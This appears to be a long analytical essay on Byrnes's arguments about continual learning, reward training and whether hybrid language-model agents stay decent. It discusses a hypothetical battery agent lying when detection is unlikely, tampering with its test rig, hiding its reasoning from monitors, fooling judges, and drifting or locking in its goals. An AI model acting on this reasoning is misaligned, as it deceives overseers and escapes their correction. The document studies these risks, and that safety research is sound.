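A grader can penalise only the lies it detects. Suppose a lie earns the battery agent g points, and the grader detects it with probability p and then deducts c points. On average the lie is worth

g − p × c

which is positive whenever p is below g/c. If a lie earns 1 point and detection costs 20, lying pays whenever the chance of detection is under 5 percent. Doubling the deduction lowers the threshold to 2.5 percent but does not remove it. An agent that cannot tell safe lies from risky ones may do best by never lying. An agent that predicts its overseers well can pick out the safe ones, so the same reward that taught the weaker agent honesty teaches the stronger one discretion.

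Byrnes argues more generally that an agent that cares only about the score can notice and copy anything an honest agent does to score well, and can also cheat when cheating would raise its score. At best, then, reward training favors neither agent.

*Foom & Doom 2* applies the idea to the stages of training. Human ratings weed out rude and incoherent behaviour, but raters cannot distinguish kindness that lasts from kindness that ends when an opportunity comes along. The ratio of lasting to temporary kindness therefore stays where pretraining left it, which is favourable, since most kind behaviour in human text is not the start of a plot. Training on tasks with checkable answers then rewards whatever succeeds, and Byrnes expects this to worsen the ratio. He describes a tradeoff in which developers gain competence but lose trustworthiness. Fixing buggy tasks that reward cheating would reduce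 the loss for a given gain in competence, but he does not know whether the loss can reach zero.

One reader of the February essay thought that pretence would often do the pretender more harm than good. Someone who exploited friends whenever it was safe would end up with few close friends, because people are good at reading each other and keeping two stories straight takes effort. Developers have further advantages over an AI, since they can see all its behaviour, look inside it and rerun it in staged situations. Byrnes replied that keeping two stories straight is easy, since people can discuss a television plot and its actors in consecutive sentences. He thinks lying tires most people emotionally because they are not sociopaths. He also doubted that looking inside a model would help for long. Developers who found a scheming model could retrain it from scratch and get another, or they could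 train against the warning signal, which would teach the model to hide its thoughts.

The reader is right that honesty wins in the formula if p is high everywhere. That is plausible for an agent its overseers understand well, but much less plausible for one that has spent ten months learning things its overseers do not know.

### The sealed box

The February version of Byrnes's sealed-box thought experiment puts millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People have done something comparable, inventing science, technology and industry with the same brains they had in 30,000 BC and without training data from outside. What would the models need in order to do the same?

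The models could write textbooks for each new field and keep them in very long context windows. Byrnes thinks this would fail. He compares it to having people from a century before linear algebra invent it in one-hour shifts, each leaving notes for the next. However good the notes are, nobody has time to become familiar enough with matrices, bases and eigenvectors to add anything. He expects a model reading about an unfamiliar science in its context window to have much the same trouble. The new knowledge therefore has to go into the weights. Since no new human text enters the box, the models have to produce the training data themselves.

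Some process must then select which of the models' ideas to keep. If the models train on whatever they rate as correct, they become more confident in their mistakes and build on them. Byrnes expects them to get dumber over enough rounds of this.

*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) offers small-scale support. In its experiments, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, generated training examples for arithmetic tasks. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked examples, 50 times the size of the generator's own training set, did worse than the generator. With a perfect checker to select the examples, accuracy nearly doubled. Even with a mediocre checker, rated around 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is random selection and 1 is perfect, the new model overtook the generator.

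Self-training needs a test of what to keep, but a test that only checks arithmetic does not give a model goals. Byrnes makes the stronger claim that the test inside the box has to select plans and strategies as well as facts, and that it amounts to an objective. His example is a mathematician who tries a proof strategy, fails, and is less likely to try it on the next similar problem. The failure has changed what the mathematician does as well as what he believes. A battery agent that learns which lines of research succeed is likewise learning how to act, and if faking a safety report worked, it would learn to do that too.

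Several readers questioned whether imitation and consequentialism are the only sources of ability (step 2). One suggested having a model think for a long time and training it on its best conclusions, or building elaborate scaffolds from ordinary code and model calls. Byrnes agreed that ordinary programming can produce impressive feats but doubted that it leads to superintelligence. He thought that training a model on its own conclusions would compound its errors, and that a scaffold would have to keep its knowledge of whole new fields in the context window. Another reader pointed out that people learn a great deal from observations that surprise them, which is neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal. This is a good objection to step 2 as an account of how an agent learns, but a weaker one to step 2 as an account of how an agent chooses what to do, because correctly predicting what each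 action will cause does not settle which one to take.

Another reader disputed the limit on imitation (step 3), arguing that because people invented writing, a perfect imitator of people could invent things like writing. Byrnes answers that language models copy what people know at a given time, not how people learn. He defends this claim in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*.

The box is also much more isolated than the settings most agents will work in. The battery agent's colleagues keep writing to it, chemists elsewhere keep publishing, and its developers can add new human data whenever they like. Even if Byrnes is right about the box, his conclusion is about a system cut off from people for centuries, and a company's agent is cut off only as far as its owners allow.

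### How fast the human share falls

Byrnes thinks that as the models in the box keep learning for centuries, the influence of pretraining "would get diluted away" until everything they do comes from the test that selects their new knowledge.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the battery agent starts with 10 units of training on human text, and each year adds 2 units of training on results that it selected by score. After t years, the human-derived share of its training is

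10 / (10 + 2t)

This falls to half after 5 years and has no lower limit. Now suppose that developers reserve 5 percent of each year's new training for character training based on the original human-like character. The share becomes

(10 + 0.05 × 2t) / (10 + 2t)

which falls at first but levels off at 5 percent.

| Years of learning | Human-derived share, no character training | Human-derived share, 5% character training |
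|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 45 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Limit | 0% | 5% |

A reader proposed this remedy in the discussion of the essay, arguing that Byrnes was wrong to assume that training for open-ended learning would become entirely consequentialist. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) suggests a little character training each day before the agent resumes work, similar to a protocol that Jackson and colleagues have tried.

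The same post gives a reason to worry even while the human share is still large. Developers can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour before release, but an agent that keeps learning on the job after release is in effect training to do well at whatever job it has. People paid by the billable hour can become less honest about their time, and people in sales often become more manipulative. A hybrid agent could pick up similar habits within weeks if its job rewarded them.

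### A share of data is not a share of influence

The table shows amounts of training data, but a small share of the data can have a large effect. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) studied language models trained further on a specialised subject, which tends to make them forget what they learned earlier. Mixing in as little as 1 percent of the original pretraining data prevented the forgetting. A 5 percent floor looks generous by that standard, but the new material in their study was just text about another subject. It did not reward the model for abandoning what it knew, as a badly designed score might reward the battery agent for abandoning its scruples.

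Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a process where the selection does push in one direction. Their model case is an image generator that offers users several pictures. The users pick the ones they like, and the next version of the generator trains on the picks. When users choose from a very large number of options, each round changes the probability of an output x to

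pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) exp(r(x)) / Z

where r(x) is how much users like the output and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. After t rounds, the starting probability has been multiplied by exp(t × r(x)), apart from the scaling. This is the formula for training with a KL penalty, with β equal to 1/t. Each round of learning therefore has the same effect as loosening the penalty that holds the agent near its human-like starting point.

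If tampering with the rig scores 1 point more than honest work, 14 rounds of this retraining raise the battery agent's chance of tampering from one in a million to more than even. Pretraining still affects how the agent chooses between plans that tie for the highest reward. Ferbach and colleagues prove that such outputs keep their original proportions, so if an honest plan and a dishonest one tied, the agent would prefer the honest one as strongly as it did at the start.

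Ferbach and colleagues also studied what happens when each round mixes in data from a fixed reference, such as real images. They show that the model then stays within a bounded KL divergence of the best fit to the real data. That sounds reassuring, but the bound can be loose. Let s be the share of reference data and Δ the extra reward for tampering. While tampering is rare, each round multiplies its probability by about

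(1 − s) × exp(Δ)

and the reference data adds back a trickle of the original behaviour. If the product is below 1, tampering stays rare. If it is above 1, tampering spreads until it runs into the floor set by the reference data.

When character training makes up 5 percent of the total, tampering stays rare if its reward advantage over honesty, Δ, is below about 0.05, and becomes common above that. With an advantage of 0.04 points, tampering settles at between four and five cases in a million. With an advantage of one point, it settles at about 92 percent. To keep tampering rare at that level, developers would have to devote about 63 percent of the training to the original character or fix the rig so that tampering no longer earns more than honesty, which would take much less effort.

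Real character training can do better than these numbers suggest if its examples address the temptation the agent faces. One example of a chemist refusing to falsify a test probably helps more here than a thousand pages of courteous email. Character training can also do worse if the agent's weights have drifted away from pretraining. Byrnes argues that it works because, in human text, people who say they will be honest usually are. If everyone who wrote those words had then lied, training a model to say them would make it a liar. As the weights drift, there is less reason to expect an agent that says the words to act on them. Developers could have a frozen copy of the original model judge the agent's conduct, but strong training would teach the agent to fool the judge, and weak training might not correct its conduct.

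Storing a fixed set of examples from the original character would avoid some of this trouble, because the examples do not change. But they cannot cover choices in a field of chemistry that the agent invented later.

### Letting existing values choose what to learn

In another reply, a reader accepted that the agent needs a test of what to keep and proposed making its existing values part of that test. The reader argued that people interpret much of what happens to them in light of values they already hold, which often strengthens those values. They also notice when success at a subgoal has taken them away from what they care about. An agent could likewise check each lesson against its character before storing it. The battery agent would use the rig to find out whether a mixture lasts, and its character to decide whether to repeat the way it got the result.

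Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, show how much a learner that trains on its own data depends on whatever checks that data. In their mathematical model, the learner tries to estimate some true values, θ*. It generates data and retrains on whatever a verifier accepts, which is only data that roughly fits the verifier's own estimate, θc. This can help a great deal in the short run by removing noise, but in the long run the learner ends up at θc, which they call the verifier's "knowledge center", and shares whatever errors the verifier has. A stricter verifier changes how fast the learner reaches θc, but the learner still ends up there.

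They found a similar short-run benefit with an image generator that started from only 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of retraining on its own verified output, it drew sharp digits, whereas without verification the digits degraded badly.

This result undercuts part of the dilution argument. The human data can shrink to almost nothing without the agent becoming ruthless, because the agent moves towards whatever standard is used for selection. If that standard is a decent character, the agent could in principle stay decent indefinitely. The result also means there is little room for error, since a slightly dishonest standard would eventually make even a scrupulous agent slightly dishonest.

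The verifier in the theory also stays fixed while the learner changes. If an agent judges its own lessons and retrains on the ones it approves, the retraining changes the judge too. If the agent is a little more tolerant of misleading its suppliers in October than it was in January, it will approve lessons it would have rejected in January. An outside judge would avoid that problem but would need to understand what the agent has learned. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes gives the example of an AI that has spent six months planning a company. A weaker supervisor cannot evaluate one of its decisions in isolation, because the decision depends on everything the AI learned in those six months. A supervisor that learned the same things might drift in the same direction.

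The reader who proposed continuing character training thought these measures together had a more than 50 percent chance of keeping agents good, but was less confident about superintelligence. Byrnes mainly objected that nobody had described the learning process in enough detail to show where its training data would come from.

### Consequentialism mixed with other motives

The claim that consequentialist search is ruthless by default (step 5) is easiest to defend for an agent that cares only about outcomes. Byrnes expects a superintelligence to have some preferences about outcomes, because ambitious projects need them, but thinks it could have other preferences too. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he distinguishes preferences about the state of the world after a course of action from preferences that can also depend on what happens along the way. Wanting a longer-lasting battery is a preference of the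 first kind, while wanting to find one without deceiving anybody is also about how it is found.

Byrnes considers three reasons why the others might disappear. The first is competition, since agents that care only about outcomes might beat those with scruples. He doubts that this is decisive, because he expects a single AI to gain lasting control and thinks it could do so without being a pure consequentialist. For example, the mathematician John von Neumann was not a pure consequentialist, but a million fast copies of him, sharing their thoughts, could probably stop any rival AI from appearing.

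A second possibility is that an agent's goals override its scruples when it reflects. Byrnes thinks people find this convincing because they picture scruples as rules that an agent resents and tries to get around. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend does not look for loopholes in friendship, and may use a lot of intelligence to become a better one. If the battery agent wants to be honest in that way, better planning will also make it better at being honest.

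The third reason is training, where Byrnes sees a real danger. If the agent that scores highest is the one that pursues the score by any means, enough training will produce that agent. He thinks this applies to the usual reward functions, which depend only on outward behaviour, and that human compassion depends on a different kind that nobody has yet worked out how to write.

So even on Byrnes's account, the ruthlessness he expects comes from the training methods that developers use, not from competent planning itself. A hybrid agent has an advantage over the designs that worry him most, because pretraining gives it preferences about how to behave before reward training begins. The argument then depends on whether those preferences survive, and steps 1 to 4 alone do not settle that.

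### When an agent reasons about its own goals

An agent could also lose its restraint without being rewarded for it. Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, imagines a helpful and ethical agent that is sorting product reviews. When it finishes a subtask, it asks what the subtask was for and returns to the larger task, and so on up to the user's request. Normally it would stop there and hand over the results. But because it is in the habit of asking what a goal is for, it could go on to ask why it does what users ask at all.

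The agent's training does not clearly specify its highest goals, because they exist only as tendencies in its weights. It might decide that its goal is to follow instructions, or to be helpful, harmless and honest as its makers intended. But it might also decide that "following instructions" just means acting on earlier text in its context window, which doesn't require any humans, or that preventing harm means forcing people to be safe.

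Herd doubts that reward training would prevent this. Training penalises an agent for changing its goal in the middle of a task, but once the agent stops doing so in training, there is nothing left to penalise. The agent's resistance to changing its goal is then about strong enough for the training tasks, and may be too weak when a new situation gives it a better reason to reconsider. If the agent has a lasting memory, reconsidering once may be enough to make the change last, and if its copies share that memory, the conclusion can reach all of them.

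A new belief can have a similar effect without changing the goal. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd gives the example of an agent whose rule is to be helpful and honest to people. If the agent comes to believe that AI agents are a type of person, the same rule now covers other AIs too. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives a human example, the philosopher Derek Parfit. He concluded that being the same person over time is only a matter of psychological continuity, and went on to argue that it is incoherent to care greatly about one's own future welfare and not at all about anyone else's.

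Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes how reflection might lead an agent to systematise its whole set of values, which means learning to treat its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians begin with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare, which explains many of those intuitions and overrides others.

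Ngo thinks two pressures determine how far this goes. One is towards simplicity, which means having one value that covers many cases, and the other is towards conservatism, which means keeping the values the agent already has. An AI that values emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might combine these into valuing gaining influence over people. One that values curiosity and access to tools might come to value power. But an AI that values obedience and human morality might combine them into valuing doing what people would want in some idealised setting, which could be better than following every instruction literally.

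Conservatism may be strong in AI systems because each training step changes a network only a little, and large networks have less need than human brains to save space by simplifying. Ngo also describes the opposite process, in which values become narrower. An AI that wants resources in general but trains only where money is useful may end up wanting just money. This narrowing could also work in people's favour. If an agent always pretends to be good, so that its hidden bad goal hardly ever affects what it does, dropping the goal and keeping the good behaviour may be simpler for the network.

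More character training slows dilution but would not stop systematisation, because it also gives a reflecting agent more values to reconcile, and some of them conflict. For example, being helpful to the company can conflict with being honest to its suppliers, and an agent that resolves this by ranking one value above the other has begun to systematise. Anthropic encourages some reflection, saying in its constitution for Claude that it hopes the model will come to endorse its values after thinking them through.

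The change can also be hard to see from outside. Ngo points out that an agent may keep behaving well after its values shift, but only as a means to something else. A supervisor who reads the battery agent's notes might catch the thought that changed its goals, but if the change happens in the weights, the supervisor may see only the same polite emails as before.

Herd adds that the result could depend on when an agent protects its goals. An agent with several goals has a reason to keep the important ones from being overwritten, and once it does, its values may become much harder to change. Herd once hoped an agent would do this early, while it still understood its goals as its developers meant them. He now thinks an agent would first want to be sure which goals matter, and would then lock in whatever it had decided.

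## Whether a continually learning language model resembles a brain

People keep learning for decades, and most of them stay decent. If a hybrid agent learned the way a brain does, that would be some evidence about how the agent will turn out. But two systems can have the same abilities without working the same way. The battery agent resembles an expert chemist in ability, which bears on how much harm it could do. A resemblance in algorithm would bear on what goals it will have, because it concerns how the agent picks its actions, what counts as success and what changes inside it as it learns.

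Byrnes thinks language models differ from brains in both respects. In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!*, which announces a revision of his series, he judged that the language models of the time were far from being able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help.

The answer also depends on what counts as the learner. A reader of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* suggested treating ChatGPT as one system across all its versions. That system has learned from consequences, since complaints and low ratings led to later versions that mislead people less. Someone looking only at ability might call this lifelong learning. But the developers choose the lessons and retrain the model, so they can review the lessons before they take effect. They would have less chance to do so with an agent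 that retrained itself every night.

### The brain as Byrnes describes it

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. One part, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume, learns from scratch. Its adjustable parameters start out random, so at first it produces little more than twitches, and its outputs become useful through a lifetime of learning. The other part, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains reactions that the genome specifies. For example, a mouse runs away when it sees a dark shape expanding overhead, without having learned to.

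This second part also sends reward signals to the first. Byrnes uses these signals to explain how roughly similar learning algorithms can produce a human who seeks status and a squirrel that buries nuts, though he calls the example oversimplified.

The division makes it hard for evolution to specify goals. The cortex stores its concepts wherever learning happens to put them, so the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent debt, popularity or a friend's grief. Evolution nevertheless got most people to care about each other. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts, which he locates in the hypothalamus and brainstem along with hunger and pain. He points out that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting, and others that control aggression. He also argues from engineering that MuZero, a game-playing program that plans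 and learns by reward, would act at random forever and never start to fight for justice if its reward were always zero.

Byrnes doubts that intelligence needs these social instincts. High-functioning sociopaths can answer quiz questions about ethics and carry out elaborate plans, yet ethics does not motivate them. A developer could therefore build a brain-like AGI without the instincts. Byrnes expects this by default, because nobody knows how to write them as code, while it is easy to think of a reward for a larger bank balance or a better solar cell. The battery agent's cycle count would be a similar reward.

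Researchers disagree about this picture of the brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises Byrnes's account as a remarkable synthesis; its author had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals for the cortex. Byrnes counts the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and the brain theorist Jeff Hawkins among those who would accept most of his account. He expects evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker to reject it, because they think the cortex comes with evolved modules. Others speak of "evolutionary pretraining", meaning that the cortex already has useful behaviour in place at birth. If they are right, a brain is somewhat more like a hybrid agent than Byrnes allows, since both would start with something an earlier process had put there, although the contents would differ because evolution had no written text to train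 on.

### Four features compared

The table follows Byrnes's account of the brain. The middle column describes the brain-like AGI that he expects developers to build if they take the easiest route.

| Feature | Human brain | Brain-like AGI by default | Hybrid agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of actions | Reward learning and planning | Reward learning and planning | Imitation of human text, which reward training and planning then modify |
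| Source of reward | Innate drives from evolution, active for life | Code that a programmer writes | Graders that developers choose, often a different one for each task |
| Timing of weight changes | Continuous | Continuous | Separate training runs, with notes and context in between |
| Origin of concern for others | Social instincts within the reward | None, unless someone works out how to write it | Characters in human text, refined by character training |

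If the reward were zero for every plan, MuZero would act at random. The hybrid agent would go on writing emails like a chemist, because in the earlier formula for training with a KL penalty, zero reward leaves the pretrained probabilities unchanged. So the hybrid agent has ways of acting that don't come from reward. By contrast, Byrnes writes in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* that human brains choose actions purely by reward learning and search.

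People copy each other too, but Byrnes thinks they do not turn predictions into actions the way pretraining does. If Alice hears Bob make a remark, she may learn to predict that he would say it and still think it is nonsense. Another researcher replied that people also absorb a good deal from others without noticing, and that language models do this more, partly because they remember much more. If so, this difference between people and language models is one of degree.

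The reward functions of brains and hybrid agents have very different histories. Evolution tested reward functions over whole lifetimes, for hundreds of millions of years. Byrnes cites a 2020 estimate by Cotra which implies that this took about as much computation as training GPT-5 a quadrillion times. No developer can search on that scale, so engineers write a reward by hand and tune a few settings. A hybrid agent's reward is also written by hand, but usually no single reward governs everything the agent does. Coding tasks reward passing tests, and conversations reward good ratings. An agent that works under one score for a year, as the battery agent does, is more like a brain in this respect than a chatbot is, but the resemblance offers little reassurance when the score is a cycle count.

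*What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that connections between neurons change on timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime, and that memory for events can work within a minute or over many years. A language model, by contrast, has a hard boundary between its context and its weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the effect of this boundary to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories.

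Engineers can copy part of how the brain learns. According to one theory, the hippocampus stores experiences quickly and the cortex then learns them gradually, mixed in with others, so that new lessons do not overwrite old ones. A battery agent that logged its tests each day and retrained each night on a mixture of new and old logs would do something similar. But it still might not learn cumulatively, as people do. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* identifies cumulative learning as the area where language models are weakest.

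The hybrid agent learns concern for others from text written mostly by people with social instincts. The text shows the model what those instincts lead people to say and do, but the model lacks the brain circuits that produce them. This difference matters most in situations nobody has written about. A chemist who discovers a new way to cheat may still feel guilty, whereas the agent has to generalise from what its character did in other cases.

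### Copying a player and copying how it improves

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, started from random weights and became an expert by playing against itself. Suppose engineers recorded thousands of its games at one stage of training and trained a language model to predict the moves. The language model might play about as well as AlphaZero did at that stage. AlphaZero would keep improving over the next million games because its program updates its weights after each batch. The language model's weights are frozen, and its training taught it which moves AlphaZero made without giving it a procedure for becoming a better player.

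Byrnes gives the sceptic a harder case, in which the imitator watches the whole process of improvement. A transformer observes a deep Q network, which learns from rewards, as it plays the video game Breakout from random initial weights through a million iterations. The engineers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes says the transformer would not keep improving over the next 10 million moves to the point of doing things its teacher had never done, even with every one of those moves in its context window.

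Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator, Solomonoff induction, would succeed. It considers every possible computer program and would eventually find the one that the deep Q network runs, but no computer could carry out that search. A real transformer can only become the best imitation that a transformer can express. With its weights fixed, it would have to reproduce in its temporary activations what another network does by changing its weights millions of times. Byrnes argues that, in practice, the only way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to run them, and whoever runs them is no longer doing imitation learning.

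The limit is less severe for short periods. Byrnes accepts a 2022 result by von Oswald and colleagues that a network can imitate a small number of weight updates within its context. So he thinks a language model can imitate a person, Joe, as he is today or after a month of studying an established branch of mathematics, because the training text includes writing by people who know that branch. But he thinks it cannot imitate how Joe would change over years of building a field that nobody has written about.

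Researchers have tried to use recordings of other learners to train networks that learn how to learn. A reader who posts as glazgogabgolab offered a paper on this, *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, as a counterexample, and pointed to a graph where the student improved much faster than its teacher. Byrnes replied that someone who watches a friend take 20 attempts to beat a video game boss, then beats it in two, has learned how to beat that boss, not how to learn. He asked for a test in which the recordings stop well before the teacher has finished improving, to see whether the student improves beyond the best play it saw. After some discussion, glazgogabgolab agreed that the graph did not show this, but still thought that other results, on tasks unlike the training ones, might be real.

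Another reader had more success with a small experiment. The reader trained a recurrent network, which passes an updated internal state from each step to the next, to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training examples lasted 50 steps, and the trained network kept learning successfully up to step 100. This contradicts the broadest reading of Byrnes's title. But that method only needs a count and an average for each machine, so a network can carry everything it has learned in a few numbers, whereas the deep Q network stores what it has learned across all of its weights.

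Several readers concluded that the obstacle is the transformer, not imitation. Byrnes partly agrees. He accepts that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its internal state could in principle imitate another learner's billion weights, but he does not expect anyone to be able to train it or afford to run it.

### A network that has never seen a matrix

In Byrnes's main thought experiment, developers train a language model on data from which they have removed linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) and everything that depends on it. They then put one or more linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window and ask hard questions that the books do not answer. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail.

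The subject's concepts are defined in terms of each other, so a typical sentence in the textbook is meaningless to someone who knows none of them. A student gets through the book because her brain changes as she reads. After some weeks the same sentence makes sense, and so do her notes. Byrnes adds that if she could send those notes back to herself on the first day, they would not help much, because she would still need weeks of study to understand them.

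The model reads each sentence with the same weights every time. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information can move up the stack or across to later tokens, but never down. Nothing that the network works out for token 12 at layer 7 can reach token 72 at layer 4. If the network must grasp matrices before it can grasp matrix multiplication, and multiplication before eigenvectors, all those steps have to fit one after another into the stack. For a network with L layers,

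serial steps in one forward pass ≤ L

where a forward pass is the computation that produces one token. Extra width does not help, because it lets the network do more things at once and not more things in sequence.

Byrnes offers some indirect evidence, though nobody had run the linear algebra experiment itself at the time of writing. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, which makes sense if models are good with concepts from that data and poor with new ones. Some people doing very original work report that models get confused and fall back on familiar ideas. Models also struggle most with large private codebases full of unusual, interconnected parts. These observations date from March 2026, and AI discoveries in mathematics since then are a harder test of the claim about original work. The observations also have other possible explanations. For example, private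 codebases are hard for newly hired programmers too.

### What written reasoning adds

A reader whom others in the thread call Alex replied that a model does not have to understand everything in one forward pass. It can write its reasoning down, and each token it writes goes back in at the bottom of the stack. For T written tokens the limit becomes

serial steps with written reasoning ≤ T × L

A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can therefore take up to a million steps in sequence instead of 100.

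But, as another reader pointed out, each return trip from the top of the stack to the bottom has to go through a single token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, so the 10,000 tokens in this example can carry at most about 21 kilobytes. That is enough for a chapter explaining matrices, but the weights of even a small network take up far more.

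Alex thought the chapter might be enough. The model could work out what a matrix is, write a clear explanation, and read it back. As it read, it would store activations for each token, which it could use when processing later tokens. The activations stored at the end of the explanation could contain a rich representation of the new concept. Alex argued that changing the stored activations is not much different in principle from changing the weights, since either changes what the network computes for the next token.

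Byrnes replied that the model's written reasoning is just more textbook material. However much the model writes, at every token it has to make sense of the whole text from scratch in one forward pass. The books in the context window already explain that a matrix can represent a linear transformation. If that sentence did not help when it appeared in a textbook, he sees no reason it would help when the model writes it. He does not think any text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a network that has never been trained on linear algebra.

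Alex agreed that no existing model was good at this kind of learning and that pretraining might not produce it, but thought reward training could. A model that scored well only when it mastered new ideas might learn to write analogies suited to its own early layers, notice when an explanation had not worked, and try another. This process would be messy and inefficient, but humans invented linear algebra through a messy and inefficient process too.

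Byrnes's claim about what one pass can do follows from the architecture, but his further claim that no possible explanation could be good enough does not. A good explanation can reduce the number of steps a reader needs, though nobody knows by how much. Alex also doubted that an agent would need to learn anything as deep as the whole of linear algebra to automate AI research, where the main concepts already exist. Similarly, a better electrolyte probably needs a new combination of known chemistry, so the battery agent could succeed, and could do harm, without learning as a brain does.

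*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* expects reward training to eventually teach models to learn continually in context if high scores require it, but warns that the method is expensive and that developers lack open-ended tasks whose rewards a model cannot game. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes a simpler version, in which developers score a model on how well its saved notes help with later tasks, both similar and dissimilar, and penalise long notes. The paper presents this idea as untested and warns that the model might learn to write very dense notes that are hard for people to read. That would remove one of the main safety advantages of notes over weight changes.

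A more ambitious approach is to have training discover the learning rule itself. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2025) tries this for networks that otherwise forget old skills. Byrnes is sceptical of this too. He thinks searching over learning algorithms takes so much computation that even ambitious attempts cover a space of around 100 bits, which is tiny compared with the code of a real learning algorithm.

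### Writing a document straight into the weights

If new knowledge has to be in the weights, a fast way of putting it there might answer Byrnes's objection. A reader called mishka pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, which the AI company Sakana presented in February 2026. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original weights alone and adds a small correction to them. If W is a square table of d × d weights, the adapted version is

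W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is small. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, the correction has 65,536 adjustable numbers, against 16.8 million in W, or about 0.4 percent as many.

Engineers normally find B and A by training on examples. Doc-to-LoRA instead uses a second network, a hypernetwork, that reads a document and produces the correction at once. According to mishka, the hypernetwork estimates where the first few thousand steps of ordinary training would have led. The battery agent could read a report on a new additive and have the contents in its weights before it booked the rig, without a training run or the need to keep the report in context.

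Byrnes called the idea cool but said it did not count as real continual learning, by which he means open-ended learning that creates new knowledge as well as storing information. Doc-to-LoRA stores what a document says, but someone still has to discover what goes into the document. The correction is also small, and a few thousand training steps is far short of the millions in his examples.

One reader suggested getting round these limits with corrections as large as the model itself, and a hypernetwork that had watched 10,000 deep Q networks learn and could apply the same sort of update repeatedly. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on whether a frozen model can really understand and create. Mishka argued that if it can, continual learning only needs to add new material without damaging the old, and methods like this one may be enough. If it cannot, Byrnes's complaint is about whether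 language models understand anything new at all, and continual learning is a side issue.

Byrnes's argument applies only to imitation and to frozen weights, so it does not rule out continual learning in hybrid agents. He says that a language model that kept retraining on its own selected outputs would be running a genuine continual learning algorithm, though he doubts it would get far. The battery agent does something like this when it retrains on its results.

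### What the differences mean for safety

The argument about serial steps also affects whether learning would change the part of an agent that holds its scruples. If Alex is right, an agent could learn a great deal with its weights frozen. The human-imitation prior would stay in place, and developers could delete any of the agent's notes they did not like, although new beliefs might still change how the agent applied its values. If Byrnes is right, deep new knowledge has to go into the weights, which also hold the prior, so an agent could go far beyond human knowledge only by altering the prior that was supposed to restrain it.

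A brain keeps its drives more separate from what it learns. Twenty years of laboratory work change much of what a chemist's cortex contains, but the drives in her hypothalamus and brainstem keep sending much the same kinds of reward. The hybrid agent has no such protected source of concern for others, because its character is in the weights that learning changes. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that developers make the final changes to a model only if it stays fixed after release, which a continually learning model does not.

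That counts against the hybrid agent, but a lifelong reward is an advantage only if the reward is good. A brain-like AGI with a drive to increase a bank balance would have that drive for as long as it ran, and nothing in its past would counteract it. It might also lose the good parts of its reward. In the FAQ, Byrnes describes an AI whose reward function includes a component that has never been triggered. Because that component has not influenced what the AI wants, a sufficiently capable AI might delete it, whereas people cannot edit their brainstems in this way.

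Resemblance to a brain is a poor guide to ruthlessness. Most people are not ruthless, but high-functioning sociopaths are, and they have brains too. The language models of early 2026 were nothing like brains, and they were mostly not ruthless. But the FAQ describes another program unlike a brain, which an evolutionary algorithm produced to play a form of tic-tac-toe on an endless board. It won by requesting moves so far away that the opposing program crashed. It had no social instincts and no human text to learn from, and its only measure of success was winning.

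A hybrid agent's lack of human instincts does not prove that it will be ruthless, because it has also learned from human text. Byrnes's warnings can still apply to it even if it is not brain-like, since he exempts language models only to the extent that imitation drives what they do. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he writes that his argument from training does not apply perfectly to today's language models and applied even less to those of previous years.

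Another researcher hopes to keep the advantages of imitation by having an AI imitate how a person learns as well as what the person does. Engineers would define a broad family of learning algorithms, including whatever algorithm people use, and use imitation to find the one that best matches a particular person, Joe. The copy's values would then change roughly as Joe's would, which ordinary reward training does nothing to ensure. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle if such a family existed, but asked why one wouldn't then run a million copies of Joe at 100 times human speed to work on AI safety. The researcher answered that it may be hard to imitate a person faithfully for 1,000 years, because no one has lived that long and it is unclear what a faithful copy would be like by then.

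## Experiments on which abilities come from imitation and which from reward

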